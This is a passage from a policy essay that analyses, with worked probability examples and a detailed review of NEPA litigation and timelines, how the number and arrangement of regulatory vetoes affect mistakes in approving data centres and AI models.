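The draft also shows the danger of relying on a single reviewer. The Commerce Department would have had to prove that a risk was imminent before acting. If it missed or ignored the danger, some of the states that might have stepped in would have lost the power to do so. That would have reduced the kind of redundancy Landau described.

Aviation shows a risk of relying on a single regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of its safety assessment to Boeing's own employees, and it let the plane keep flying after one crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. A second crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. China's regulator grounded the plane the next day and Europe's the day after that, but the FAA waited until 13 March. The other regulators acted too late to save anyone on those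 flights, but they could ground the plane without waiting for the FAA.

A national AI reviewer would also answer to politicians. An administration that agreed with Sacks could appoint someone who never used the power to block, and one with a grudge against a company could use it too readily. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, which is understandable after an order took Fable 5 offline in June. Bagley's warning applies here too, since every procedural right gives a developer with good lawyers another way to delay. If the reviewer had to win in court before a block took effect, millions of people might already be using the model. Congress could avoid much of this by letting a block take effect at once and giving the developer a quick appeal.

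Some safety advocates think that even a good national review would be too small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. On this reasoning, an American refusal has the same weakness as a county's, because the work can continue elsewhere. Amodei would tighten export controls on chips to protect the American lead, then use part of that lead to proceed more cautiously.

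## How the number and order of vetoes change the mistakes made

The effect of a refusal depends on how many other bodies have to agree and how many other places a developer can try. Simple probability shows how much these numbers matter.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz showed that the way reviewers are arranged affects whether they more often approve bad projects or refuse good ones. In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. Vetoes in series work this way. A data centre might need zoning from the county, a water permit from the state and a grid connection from the energy commission, and any of the three can stop it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. Vetoes in parallel work this way, because a developer that one county turns away can apply to another.

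### Adding reviewers and adding places

Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of safe projects and 30% of harmful ones, such as those that would dry up the neighbours' wells. These rates and the other figures in the worked examples below are invented. Suppose also that the reviewers make their mistakes independently.

If each reviewer independently approves 90% of safe projects and 30% of harmful ones, three reviewers in series approve 73% of safe projects and 2.7% of harmful ones. Five reviewers approve 59% of safe projects and 0.24% of harmful ones. If 1,000 developers applied and 100 of the projects were harmful, three reviewers would approve about 656 safe projects and 3 harmful ones. Five would approve about 531 safe projects and probably no harmful ones.

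When places are in parallel, a harmful project is blocked only if every place refuses it. One county refuses a harmful project 70% of the time, and five counties all refuse it 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A developer who can try five counties therefore gets a harmful project through 83% of the time, and one who can try ten succeeds 97% of the time. Safe projects nearly always get built, because one county's mistaken refusal hardly matters if the next county approves.

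| Arrangement | Safe projects approved | Harmful projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% |
| Three reviewers in series | 73% | 2.7% |
| Five reviewers in series | 59% | 0.24% |
| Five places, one approval needed | Over 99% | 83% |
| Ten places, one approval needed | Over 99% | 97% |
| Ten places, two approvals needed at each | Over 99% | 61% |
| Ten places, three approvals needed at each | Over 99% | 24% |

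The last two rows are closest to American practice, in which each site needs several permits but a developer can choose among many sites. Two reviewers both approve a harmful project 9% of the time, so one place refuses it 91% of the time, but all ten places refuse it only 39% of the time. Each place would have to require three independent approvals before the ten together stopped more harmful projects than a single reviewer whose refusal was final.

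Strict counties can do little about a lax one. If one of ten counties approved 90% of harmful projects and the other nine each approved 30%, then 99.6% of the projects would get through. If the nine cut their approval rate to 10%, 96% would still get through.

When a developer needs approval from only one of several counties, refusals do delay harmful projects more than safe ones. A developer with ten counties to try makes an average of 3.2 applications for a harmful project and 1.1 for a safe one. If each application took six months, the harmful project would spend about 19 months in review and the safe one about 7. The developer could remove most of that difference by applying to several counties at once.

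An arrangement between the two extremes can make fewer mistakes overall. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies committees that approve a project only if it gets a minimum number of votes. If four of five reviewers must agree, the committee approves 92% of safe projects and 3.1% of harmful ones. Three reviewers in series are only slightly better at stopping harmful projects, and they wrongly refuse 27% of safe ones, compared with the committee's 8%. The committee's drawbacks are that it needs two more reviews and that no single member has a veto. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which applies these ideas to decisions that people and AI make together, cites a 2010 study by Christensen and Knudsen that found the same advantage and drawbacks in other mixed arrangements.

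### When reviewers share their mistakes

The argument from redundancy depends on reviewers erring independently. Suppose that half the time all three reviewers in a series rely on the developer's file. In those cases they amount to one reviewer, and a harmful project gets through 30% of the time. In the other half it gets through 2.7% of the time. The average is about 16%, six times the rate for independent reviewers. Even this assumes that relying on the file catches harmful projects as often as an ordinary reviewer does. If the file never revealed the problem, 51% of harmful projects would pass.

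Unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of safety than one reviewer's approval if the reviewers all rely on the same misleading files. One honest reviewer is three times as likely to approve a safe project as a harmful one. If developers supply misleading files only for harmful projects, and all three reviewers rely on them for the same half of those projects, the panel approves 73% of safe projects and 51% of harmful ones. The panel is then only 1.4 times as likely to approve a safe project as a harmful one.

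Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, added correlated errors to Sah and Stiglitz's model. They proved that when every reviewer must agree, wrongful approvals rise steadily with the correlation, until at almost perfect correlation the committee performs like a single reviewer. They then had 28 language models judge questions such as whether a computer program was correct or whether evidence supported a claim. Even models from different families had error correlations of about 0.6. At that level, Li and Hai's formula implies that three reviewers with the rates used here would approve about 12% of harmful projects. A planning office that had three chatbots check the same file would therefore get much less protection than three independent reviewers would provide.

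Adding reviewers to a panel does little to remove a bias they share. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that averaging the scores of twelve reviewers whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent reviewers would. Random mistakes still average out, so the panel's scores become steadier without becoming much less biased.

For vetoes in parallel, however, shared judgement can help. If all ten counties relied on one honest assessment, a harmful project would get through 30% of the time, instead of 97% when they judge independently, because a developer could not keep applying until some county made a mistake. Independent judges can disagree widely even when they apply the same standard. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent the same submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021, and Arbuzov reports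 that each time the other committee rejected about half the papers that one accepted. The comparison with data-centre permits is imperfect, but a developer refused by one county may well have good reason to apply to a neighbouring one.

### When another reviewer is worth having

When every reviewer must approve a project, each extra reviewer stops some harmful projects and some safe ones, so whether the reviewer is worth having depends on how bad the harm is. If nine of ten projects are safe and worth 1 each, and the tenth is harmful, an extra reviewer is worth having only if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the value of the safe projects it is expected to stop.

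The first reviewer wrongly refuses a tenth of the nine safe projects, which loses 0.9, and stops the harmful project 70% of the time. The review is therefore worthwhile if 70% of the harm is more than 0.9, so the harm must exceed about 1.3. The second reviewer sees only what the first approved, on average 8.1 safe projects and 0.3 of a harmful one. Refusing a tenth of those safe projects loses 0.81, and stopping 70% of the remaining harm saves 0.21 times the original harm, so the harm must exceed about 3.9 for the second review to be worthwhile. This threshold rises to about 11.6 for the third reviewer, 35 for the fourth and 104 for the fifth.

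The threshold triples each time because a safe project is three times as likely to be approved as a harmful one. Each reviewer therefore leaves the next with fewer harmful projects to catch but nearly as many safe ones to refuse by mistake. The thresholds are also higher when harmful projects are rarer. If one project in a hundred were harmful instead of one in ten, the first three would be about 14, 42 and 127. Sah and Stiglitz concluded more generally that fewer levels of review are worth having when the initial projects are better.

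A risk to the neighbours' wells probably justifies one or two good reviews. An AI model that might help somebody start an epidemic could do harm worth many thousands of times the value of a safe project, which would justify a long series of reviewers if each could recognise a dangerous model. A county board usually can't. Suppose that nine in ten proposed data centres are safe and worth 1 each, and that the board approves 90% of proposals whether or not the models are dangerous. On average, its refusals lose 0.9 in safe projects and prevent a tenth of the harm from the dangerous one, so they are worthwhile only if that harm exceeds 9. But if it does, refusing all ten would be better still. When a reviewer cannot tell safe models from dangerous ones, one of the two simpler policies, approving everything or refusing everything, always does at least as well. Some supporters of a moratorium think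 that AI as a whole does more harm than good, and for them the board's poor judgement of models is no objection.

These thresholds leave out the reviewers' time and the delay that reviews cause. Sah and Stiglitz found that delay is greatest when reviews happen in series, since each reviewer waits for the one before. If waiting for the third review took 5% off the value of every safe project it approved, the threshold for that review would rise from 11.6 to about 17. Agencies could avoid some of this delay by reviewing a project at the same time, but some of them would then study projects that another agency was about to refuse.

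The calculation also assumes that each reviewer works as hard as they would alone. A water official who knows that two more agencies will check the file may read it quickly. If each of three reviewers approved 45% of harmful projects instead of 30%, together they would approve 9.1%, slightly more than the 9% that two careful reviewers would approve. If each approved two-thirds, together they would approve about 30%, the same as one careful reviewer.

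### When each body wants something for its consent

Some bodies hold up a project to get paid for approving it. In 1998 the legal scholar Michael Heller introduced the term "anticommons" for a resource that too many people can stop others from using, as opposed to a commons, such as an open fishery, which too many people can use and so deplete. His example was Moscow after communism, where shops stood empty because a tenant needed permission from several agencies, while traders sold goods from kiosks in the street.

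Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, modelled the idea with a car park. Suppose that 120 drivers would park for free, and that each dollar added to the price deters ten of them. A single owner makes the most money by charging $6, and 60 drivers park. Now suppose that drivers need a green permit from one seller and a red permit from another. Each seller considers their own lost sales but not the other's. They end up charging $4 each, so parking costs $8 and only 40 drivers come. Three sellers charge $3 each, and 30 drivers come. When demand falls linearly with price, as it does here, *n* sellers cut use to 1/(*n* + 1) of what it would be if parking were free.

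The sellers lose as well. One owner takes in $360, two sellers share $320 and three share $270. Similarly, a county may want a new road, a water board a treatment works and a town a community fund. Each request may be reasonable alone, but the total may drive the developer away. One joint negotiation could raise more money and lose fewer projects. In a later model, *Fragmentation in Property*, underuse keeps rising as the number of owners grows.

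The formula 1/(*n* + 1) probably overstates what happens with permits, and Buchanan and Yoon explain why. Officials may not want to raise as much money as possible, and the law may let them refuse only for particular reasons. Some objectors would not accept any payment, so a price model does not describe them. Buchanan heard of a case in Sardinia in which an investor in a seaside and hunting resort needed permits from several agencies, including the tourist board and the wildlife protection agency. An official whose job is to protect wildlife may refuse the permit however much the investor offers.

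Heller's Moscow example is also open to dispute. Sawers (2010), in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, argues that scarce credit, taxes, corruption and organised crime explain the kiosks better. A trader who could not borrow or feared attracting gangsters had reason to stay small even if one agency could have approved a shop.

### Agreeing because everyone else has agreed

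Reviewers may also misreport their judgement for an unselfish reason. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied juries that can convict only by a unanimous vote. A juror's vote decides the outcome only if every other juror votes to convict. A juror with doubts may therefore reason that, if their vote matters, everyone else found the evidence convincing and the doubts are probably mistaken. If many jurors think this way, a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence of guilt than it seems. In their model, juries can then often convict the innocent and acquit the guilty, and a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent person.

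The same thing can happen to a panel that reviews projects. Suppose again that one project in ten is harmful, and that the harm is 5 times the value of a safe project. A lone reviewer whose inspection turns out badly should put the chance of harm at 44% and refuse the project. If three reviewers must all approve, one reviewer's refusal matters only when the other two have approved, and two honest approvals lower the chance of harm from 44% to 8%. Approving is then the better choice, so the reviewer has reason to ignore the bad inspection.

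If all three reviewers always approved despite their doubts, nobody could learn anything from their approvals, and a reviewer with doubts would again have reason to object. The panel's behavior is stable when a reviewer with doubts approves about a quarter of the time. The panel then approves 10% of harmful projects and 79% of safe ones. Two reviewers would have no reason to hide their doubts, and would approve 9% of harmful projects and 81% of safe ones. Adding the third reviewer therefore makes both mistakes slightly more common. With five reviewers who reason this way, the panel approves 14% of harmful projects, compared with 0.24% if all five were honest.

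Sah and Stiglitz argued in 1988 that reviewers like these would vote honestly, but they compared honest voting only with voting the exact opposite way, not with approving everything. The temptation to defer depends on how bad the harm is. Members of a three-person panel have no reason to defer once the harm exceeds 11.6 times the value of a safe project, which is also the point at which a third reviewer becomes worth having. Officials who think they are guarding against an epidemic should therefore be much less ready to suppress their doubts than officials guarding against noise.

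Procedure also affects how many mistakes are made. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds to a model of jury voting either the possibility of a mistrial or discussion before the vote. Under fairly general conditions, honest voting then becomes stable, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. A planning board can often postpone an application until the developer answers a question, which resembles a mistrial, and agencies can publish their findings for one another to read. An official who signs last and must approve or reject by a fixed deadline can do neither.

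### The lone builder and the lone blocker

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone but can each act alone. In 1859, for example, the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, and one person's misjudgment was enough to let rabbits overrun much of the country's farmland.

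"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" models a group in which each person estimates the value of an action with some random error. If the true value is −1 and the typical error is 1, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile. If any of four people can act alone, the chance that at least one does is about half. This is the unilateralist's curse, and it is the problem with vetoes in parallel. When nine counties have refused a project and a tenth accepts it, the tenth may well be the one that misjudged it most.

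The curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block something good. If a project's true value is +1 and four well-meaning bodies can each veto it, at least one will block it about half the time. Bostrom and colleagues point to the United Nations Security Council, whose five permanent members can each veto a resolution, often in the name of the common good. With the approval rates used earlier, five vetoes in series stop 41% of safe projects, even if no body acts selfishly or delays its decision.

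Their remedy is to imagine being the only one who disagrees and ask how likely that would be if the disagreement were correct. In their model, when four people can each act alone, each should act only if the estimated value is above 1, not just above zero. A person who can block should likewise refuse only if the estimate is below −1. A majority vote also does well in their simulations, coming close to the result people would get if they knew the true value.

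But imagining oneself as the lone dissenter leads a juror to convict despite doubts. The same reasoning helps a reviewer decide well if the other reviewers examined the same danger and found it small, but it is a mistake if they never examined it. Suppose a water board has measured the aquifer, while the county, the state and the grid commission have all relied on the developer's estimate. Their three approvals give the board almost no reason to doubt its own figures.

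Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support deferring to the group. Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues presumably thought it was wrong to leak the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, so an official who deferred to them would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, builds on their admission to defend acting alone. Some lone blockers can be defended too, such as the Chinese regulator that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the American one did.

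The model also assumes that everyone is trying to judge the common good. A town that refuses a data centre because its generators are noisy may have judged the harm to itself accurately but given no weight to benefits elsewhere. Giving the town more information would not change its vote, though quieter generators might.

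## What environmental review has changed, and what it has cost

Environmental review is the longest-running American experiment in letting outsiders delay projects. For more than fifty years, opponents have been able to ask a federal judge to stop a highway, pipeline or logging plan on the grounds that the government didn't study its environmental effects properly. Researchers have counted the lawsuits and measured how long they took, but they know much less about how review has affected rivers and forests.

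### How the law works

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. It covers agencies' own projects and private projects that need federal land, money or permission. Most data centres are on private land, so NEPA applies to them only when they need something like a federal wetlands permit.

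The agency can study a project at three levels. A categorical exclusion covers routine actions that normally do little harm. If the effects are uncertain, the agency writes a short environmental assessment, which ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to study further. For the full study, called an environmental impact statement, the agency has traditionally published a draft that compares the project with alternatives, invited comments, answered them in a final version and then announced its decision. Full statements make up 1% of NEPA decisions, according to Ruple, Pleune and Heiny in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, but they cover most of the big, contested projects.

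Opponents can then sue, a possibility Congress never discussed in its debates on the studies, according to Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*. Most of the 423 studies that state highway departments drafted between June and August 1971 had fewer than 15 pages. Once judges began to enforce the duty to write them, agencies made them much longer to protect themselves in court.

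But judges enforce only the duty to study. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a developer wanted to build a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. A lower court had told the Forest Service to produce a full plan for limiting the damage, including harm to the valley's mule deer. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It wrote that the Forest Service could lawfully have issued the permit even if it expected to lose the entire herd, provided it had first studied the effects properly.

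So the veto that NEPA gives opponents amounts to a lawsuit over paperwork. Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* explains that when a judge finds a fault in the study, the default remedy is to cancel the agency's approval of the project. The agency can then correct the study and approve the same project again. The delay can still be enough to stop the project if the developer runs out of money or a new administration takes office.

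California's Environmental Quality Act, also from 1970, goes further. State and local agencies may not approve a project that would do significant harm if a feasible alternative or protective measure would substantially reduce that harm. If significant harm remains, officials can still approve the project, but they must explain in writing why the benefits outweigh it. They must also have a programme to check that the developer carries out the promised measures. Because the act covers private projects that need a discretionary local permit, it can apply to a data centre that NEPA does not cover.

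Environmental review also gives neighbours more grounds to sue. In 2023 a California appeals court stopped the University of California from building housing for about 1,100 students in Berkeley, partly because the university had not studied the noise that students might make at parties. The legislature changed the law that year, and the state's Supreme Court ruled for the university in 2024.

### How long the studies take

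The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, published the latest official figures in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). It timed 1,903 full statements from the public notice that opens a study to the final version. The median fell from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. A few took far longer, including 15 that took between 13 and 14 years.

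Short assessments are faster. Those that the Department of Transportation started and finished between 2021 and 2023 took an average of 9.6 months.

These figures leave out the preparation before the public notice, the gap between the final study and the decision (a median of 2.8 months), and statements that agencies abandoned. They do include delays from developers' design changes and late funding from Congress, so some of the 2.2 years was not spent studying the environment.

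Since 2007, California's transport department, Caltrans, has done most of the federal government's NEPA work on the state's highway projects, which removed one reviewer from the process. The median time from public notice to final impact statement was 193.9 months before the change and 69.9 months after it, according to figures Caltrans compiled up to March 2026. That comparison is weak because the earlier group has only five statements. The comparison for short assessments is better, with 31 projects before the change and 344 after. Their median time to a finding of no significant impact fell from 54.1 months to 39.7. Removing a reviewer apparently saved about a year on these assessments, but the state still took more than three years to complete them.

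### Who sues, and how often they win

Opponents challenge about one in 450 NEPA decisions, and the law's supporters often cite this figure to show that lawsuits are rare. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* objects that the count includes exclusions for things as minor as picnics, which almost nobody sues over.

Bennon and Wilson studied 355 large energy and transport projects whose full impact statements came out between 2010 and 2018. They searched legal databases for lawsuits against each project and checked its status as of 2022. Opponents had filed lawsuits against 28% of the projects, and 89% of those projects faced a NEPA claim.

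| Type of project | Number studied | Share facing a lawsuit | Average length of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 22 | 64% | 2.4 years |
| Light rail | 16 | 50% | 5.1 years |
| Wind power | 13 | 38% | 3.6 years |
| Power lines | 42 | 31% | 3.8 years |
| New highways | 31 | 26% | 9.6 years |
| Highway improvements | 71 | 20% | 7.1 years |

Solar farms, which most environmentalists want more of, faced more lawsuits than highways. Bennon and Wilson think this is because people sue over local damage, such as the loss of desert habitat, and a judge looks only at that complaint. The judge doesn't have to weigh the damage against the coal that the solar farm would replace. Private developers may also accept a higher risk of being sued to finish the review quickly, while public highway departments keep revising their studies to make them easier to defend in court.

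By late 2022, 14% of the projects had been cancelled and fewer than half were operating. Projects that faced lawsuits were more likely to be cancelled, even after Bennon and Wilson controlled for project type. That doesn't prove the lawsuits caused the cancellations, since a badly planned project is likely to attract opponents and to fail for other reasons.

The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that favours faster permitting, examined 387 appeals between 2013 and 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation*. Campaign groups and other non-profits brought 72% of the cases, and ten organisations brought 35% of those. Agencies won about 80% of the time. On average, 4.2 years passed between the agency's study and the end of the appeal.

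Eric Biber, an environmental lawyer, criticised these numbers on the blog Legal Planet because the sample leaves out every case that ended before an appeal. The Breakthrough Institute then added trial courts in *The Procedural Hangover*, which covers more than 1,400 cases that spent a median of one year and seven months in court. In 26% of the rulings, the judge found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to fix it.

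In Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025), Biber argues that the larger sample still misses many cases that settled, which may have ended sooner. He also rejects the institute's suggestion that most of the suits are frivolous. A low success rate can't establish that, because it depends on which cases the two sides chose to settle.

A lawsuit does not necessarily delay a project, because work can often continue unless a judge orders it to stop. Of 12 solar projects that opponents challenged after a full environmental impact statement, four were generating power before the last appeal ended, according to Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*. The paper also found that wind and solar projects took about as long to develop whether or not somebody sued. But lawsuits helped to end three projects and seriously delayed six more.

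A developer can also win almost every lawsuit and still abandon the project. Cape Wind, a wind farm planned off the coast of Massachusetts, took eight years to get its permits. Wealthy owners of beachfront houses then helped pay for a series of lawsuits. The developer won 31 of 32, according to the Institute for Progress's *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy*, but gave up in 2017 without building a turbine.

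### Choosing the court

Opponents of a federal project can often sue where they live, where the project is, or in Washington, D.C., where the agency is based. This gives them some room for forum shopping. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, counted 471 federal appeals rulings from 2006 to 2025. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, issued 49%, and the D.C. Circuit issued 18%. The other ten circuits issued the remaining third.

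Much of that concentration arises because the West has most of the country's national forests and other federal land, and the D.C. Circuit hears many challenges to federal energy decisions. But plaintiffs also had a reason to prefer western courts. Bennon and Wilson cite research finding that, in cases between 2001 and 2015, plaintiffs were twice as likely to win at trial inside the Ninth Circuit as outside it.

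### What the delays cost

Environmental studies cost little compared with the projects they cover. Between 2003 and 2012, the Department of Energy spent an average of $5.8 million on a full environmental impact statement and $110,000 on a shorter environmental assessment. The larger expense is changing the project or delaying its construction.

The best evidence on that cost is about roads. In *Infrastructure Costs*, Brooks and Liscow (2023) found that government spending per new mile of interstate highway more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s, after adjusting for inflation. Higher prices for labour and materials explained little of the increase. Rising incomes and house prices statistically accounted for about half of it. Brooks and Liscow also found "suggestive evidence" that citizens' growing power to influence government decisions contributed.

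One way this could happen is through less direct routes. Broadstreet's *Infrastructure Revolts* explains that highways became more winding after 1970, perhaps because planners had to steer around people and places they would once have built straight through. The timing fits NEPA as a cause, but other laws and a general change in public attitudes came at about the same time, and Brooks and Liscow's figures can't separate their effects.

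The early roads were also cheaper partly because Interstate construction forced hundreds of thousands of households from their homes, many with little compensation. If a curve in the road saved a neighbourhood, some of the extra spending brought a benefit that cost per mile doesn't measure.

Delay may itself harm the environment in forests, where the Forest Service thins trees and deliberately burns undergrowth to reduce the risk of severe wildfires. Sutherland and Edwards (2022) matched the agency's records of NEPA decisions with the dates when this work began. The Property and Environment Research Center (PERC), which favours market solutions to environmental problems, published their study, *Does Environmental Review Worsen the Wildfire Crisis?* According to a passage quoted in C3 News Magazine, thinning began an average of 3.6 years after the review started, and burning began after an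 average of 4.7 years. For projects that needed a full environmental impact statement, the averages were 5.3 and 7.2 years.

California Insider's *Red Tape Stokes Devastating Wildfires* reports that even the thinning projects that qualified for an exclusion took 2.9 years to start. Projects that needed a full statement took about 2.4 years longer, probably in part because they were larger and more difficult. Struthers, Murenbeeld and Williamson, in *Environmental impact assessments not the main barrier to timely forest management*, conclude that environmental review is not the main cause of delay. Between 2009 and 2021, complying with NEPA took 7% to 21% of the timelines of Forest Service land projects, often less than issuing the contracts did.

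In 2021 large wildfires burned several areas that the Forest Service planned to treat, while the plans were under review or being challenged in court, according to Pitchstone Waters' *How Environmental Red Tape Inflames Wildfire Risk*. The Breakthrough Institute's main example is the Smokey Project, a plan to treat about 7,000 acres of the Mendocino National Forest in California. The Forest Service finished its review in 2012, and an environmental group sued the next year to protect the northern spotted owl. In 2017 a judge agreed that the agency had not studied the owl's habitat properly, and halted the work until March 2018. The group lost its final appeal in 2019. In 2020 the largest fire in California's history burned the whole area, including the owl's habitat.

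The Breakthrough Institute admits that nobody can tell how much difference the thinning would have made to a fire of more than a million acres. The judge's order also accounts for only 13 months of the eight years between the review and the fire. But delay can do harm, and a review that covers only the effects of acting will miss it. Since 2023, NEPA has also required agencies to study the harm that not acting could cause.

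### Whether the predictions come true

Few people check an impact statement's forecasts after construction. Of 239 forecasts from 29 American statements that were checked in the 1980s, relatively few were plainly wrong, but only 30% were clearly close to what happened. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were too vague to disprove, as a forecast of "some increase in traffic" would be.

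A British audit had similar trouble. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* examined 865 predictions for 28 projects, using site visits, interviews and documents. The auditors could check only 56% of the predictions, and the rest often lacked data or were too vaguely worded. Of the predictions they could check, 79% were accurate or nearly so. They found only six effects that nobody had predicted, which suggests that assessors usually know which effects to look for even when they can't say how severe those effects will be.

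It is also hard to know whether developers keep their promises. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) comments on other agencies' impact statements. In *The EPA's Comments Improve the Environmental Impact Statement Process*, the EPA Office of Inspector General concluded that the comments made the statements better, but that the EPA needed to verify that agencies did what they had agreed to do.

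There is better evidence that review changes plans. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 impact statements from a 22-year period and found that public comments led to a substantive change in 62% of them. In 45 of the 108, agencies changed their plans for limiting the damage and always gave public comments as the reason. Agencies have some incentive to say that they listened, so the true share may be lower. A changed plan may also make little difference in practice.

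In some cases, environmental review made a large difference. In the late 1990s the Department of Energy prepared an impact statement for its nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and had to consider what a wildfire would do there. The laboratory then cleared trees and brush near buildings that held radioactive material. In May 2000 a fire burned thousands of acres of the laboratory's land, but those buildings survived.

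In another case, the Quechan Tribe sued and in 2010 persuaded a judge to halt a large solar project on federal land in California's Imperial Valley. The developers sold it, and the new owner built on nearby farmland, which avoided the tribe's objections to the original site. A refusal that only displaces a project can still reduce harm when the harm depends on the project's location.

None of these studies compares the air, water or wildlife around reviewed projects with conditions around similar projects that were not reviewed. Bennon and Wilson believe NEPA has probably helped the environment, because officials who must study damage will sometimes avoid it, but they think this would be impossible to prove. AASHTO's proposal, *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, would at least compare predicted effects with actual ones. Pacific Northwest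 National Laboratory has assembled the largest public collection of NEPA documents, which the Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) uses to study energy projects. The documents record only what agencies wrote, so researchers would still have to measure what happened afterwards.

### The cutbacks since 2023

Congress set limits on environmental reviews in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. An agency now has two years to finish a full statement, which may normally run to 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex. It has one year and 75 pages for a short assessment. Agencies can extend the deadlines. In 2024, the first full year under the new law, they finished 41% of full statements within two years, the same share as in 2022, and most of the recent improvement in speed came before Congress set the deadlines.

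The larger changes came in 2025. President Trump declared an energy emergency, and agencies cut the review time for certain energy projects to 14 days for an environmental assessment and 28 days for a full environmental impact statement, according to Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*. Wind and solar projects did not qualify. In July, Trump also ordered agencies to look for exclusions that could cover large data centres.

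The administration also withdrew the central rules that had governed how every agency applied NEPA since the 1970s. The Coalition to Protect America's National Parks (2025) complained that sixteen agencies then rewrote their own procedures at the same time and gave the public 30 days to comment on several hundred pages. Some of the new procedures no longer require an agency to publish a draft statement for comment, the step that Stava and colleagues found so influential. The White House council made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

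The Supreme Court made lawsuits over environmental reviews harder to win in May 2025. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal railway regulator had written a study of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court faulted it for not analyzing in enough detail the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. All eight justices who took part sided with the regulator. The majority told judges to defer to agencies on what to study and how deeply, and said that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects. It added that a flawed study doesn't always justify cancelling the approval.

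By Danko and colleagues' count, agencies won 92% of the appeals that followed in 2025, compared with 71% for the year as a whole. The Supreme Court may narrow the law again. In March 2026 it agreed to hear a case about whether the Air Force should have done a NEPA review before it applied for a permit to destroy old munitions on a beach in Guam.

If a company needed federal land for a data centre, the agency would study the centre's water use and generators, but after *Seven County* it could probably leave the effects of the models out of its review. Even before 2025, no court had required an agency to study whether a data centre's models could help someone build a weapon.

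California also narrowed its environmental review law. In June 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed exemptions for most apartment buildings in built-up areas, along with clinics, day-care centres, food banks and some advanced factories. Data centres were not exempted, so California's towns can still subject them to environmental review. New York, by contrast, is studying the environmental effects of data centres as a group.

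People disagree about whether the federal changes will benefit the public. *Price of Speed*, a critical essay on the 2025 cutbacks, accepts that the country needs more energy and infrastructure but argues that the Trump administration is using public support for faster building to remove safeguards, without ensuring that the public benefits in return.

### Study, or the fear of a lawsuit

If officials change a project because they learn something from a study, a town could get much of the benefit by ordering a study, without the power to refuse the project. The town would also need a veto if officials make changes because they fear a judge.

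The Los Alamos case supports the first explanation. The Department of Energy had its own reasons to keep a fire away from radioactive material, and it only needed to learn about the danger. Most of the changes that Stava and colleagues found also happened without a court order, though the agencies all knew they could be sued.

Fear of lawsuits clearly affects officials too. In a 2010 survey that Bennon and Wilson cite, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit above the likely environmental damage when they decided whether a project needed a full statement. Officials who feared a lawsuit spent time on whatever a judge might criticise, which made studies longer but may not have made projects better.

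The record of the federal agency that manages most desert solar sites is more encouraging. Opponents sued over many of the solar and wind projects it rushed through around 2010, and they mostly lost. Resources for the Future found no new lawsuits against the agency's solar and wind reviews after early 2014. It suggests that opponents may have decided to negotiate earlier, and that the agency and developers may have learned to consult tribes and avoid sensitive land. If so, even unsuccessful lawsuits led developers to choose better sites.

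The risk of losing in court is small. If opponents sue over 28% of large projects and win about a quarter of those cases, roughly 7% of projects lose. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different sets of cases. But a few years' delay can ruin a private developer, so a 7% risk is enough to change how all of them plan.

The cutbacks of 2025 will provide a better test of why agencies change their plans. Agencies still have to study their projects, but judges are now much less likely to stop them. If agencies change their plans as often as before, the information from those studies was probably the main reason. If changes become rare, the threat of a lawsuit mattered more, although an administration that wants faster approvals might have made fewer changes anyway.

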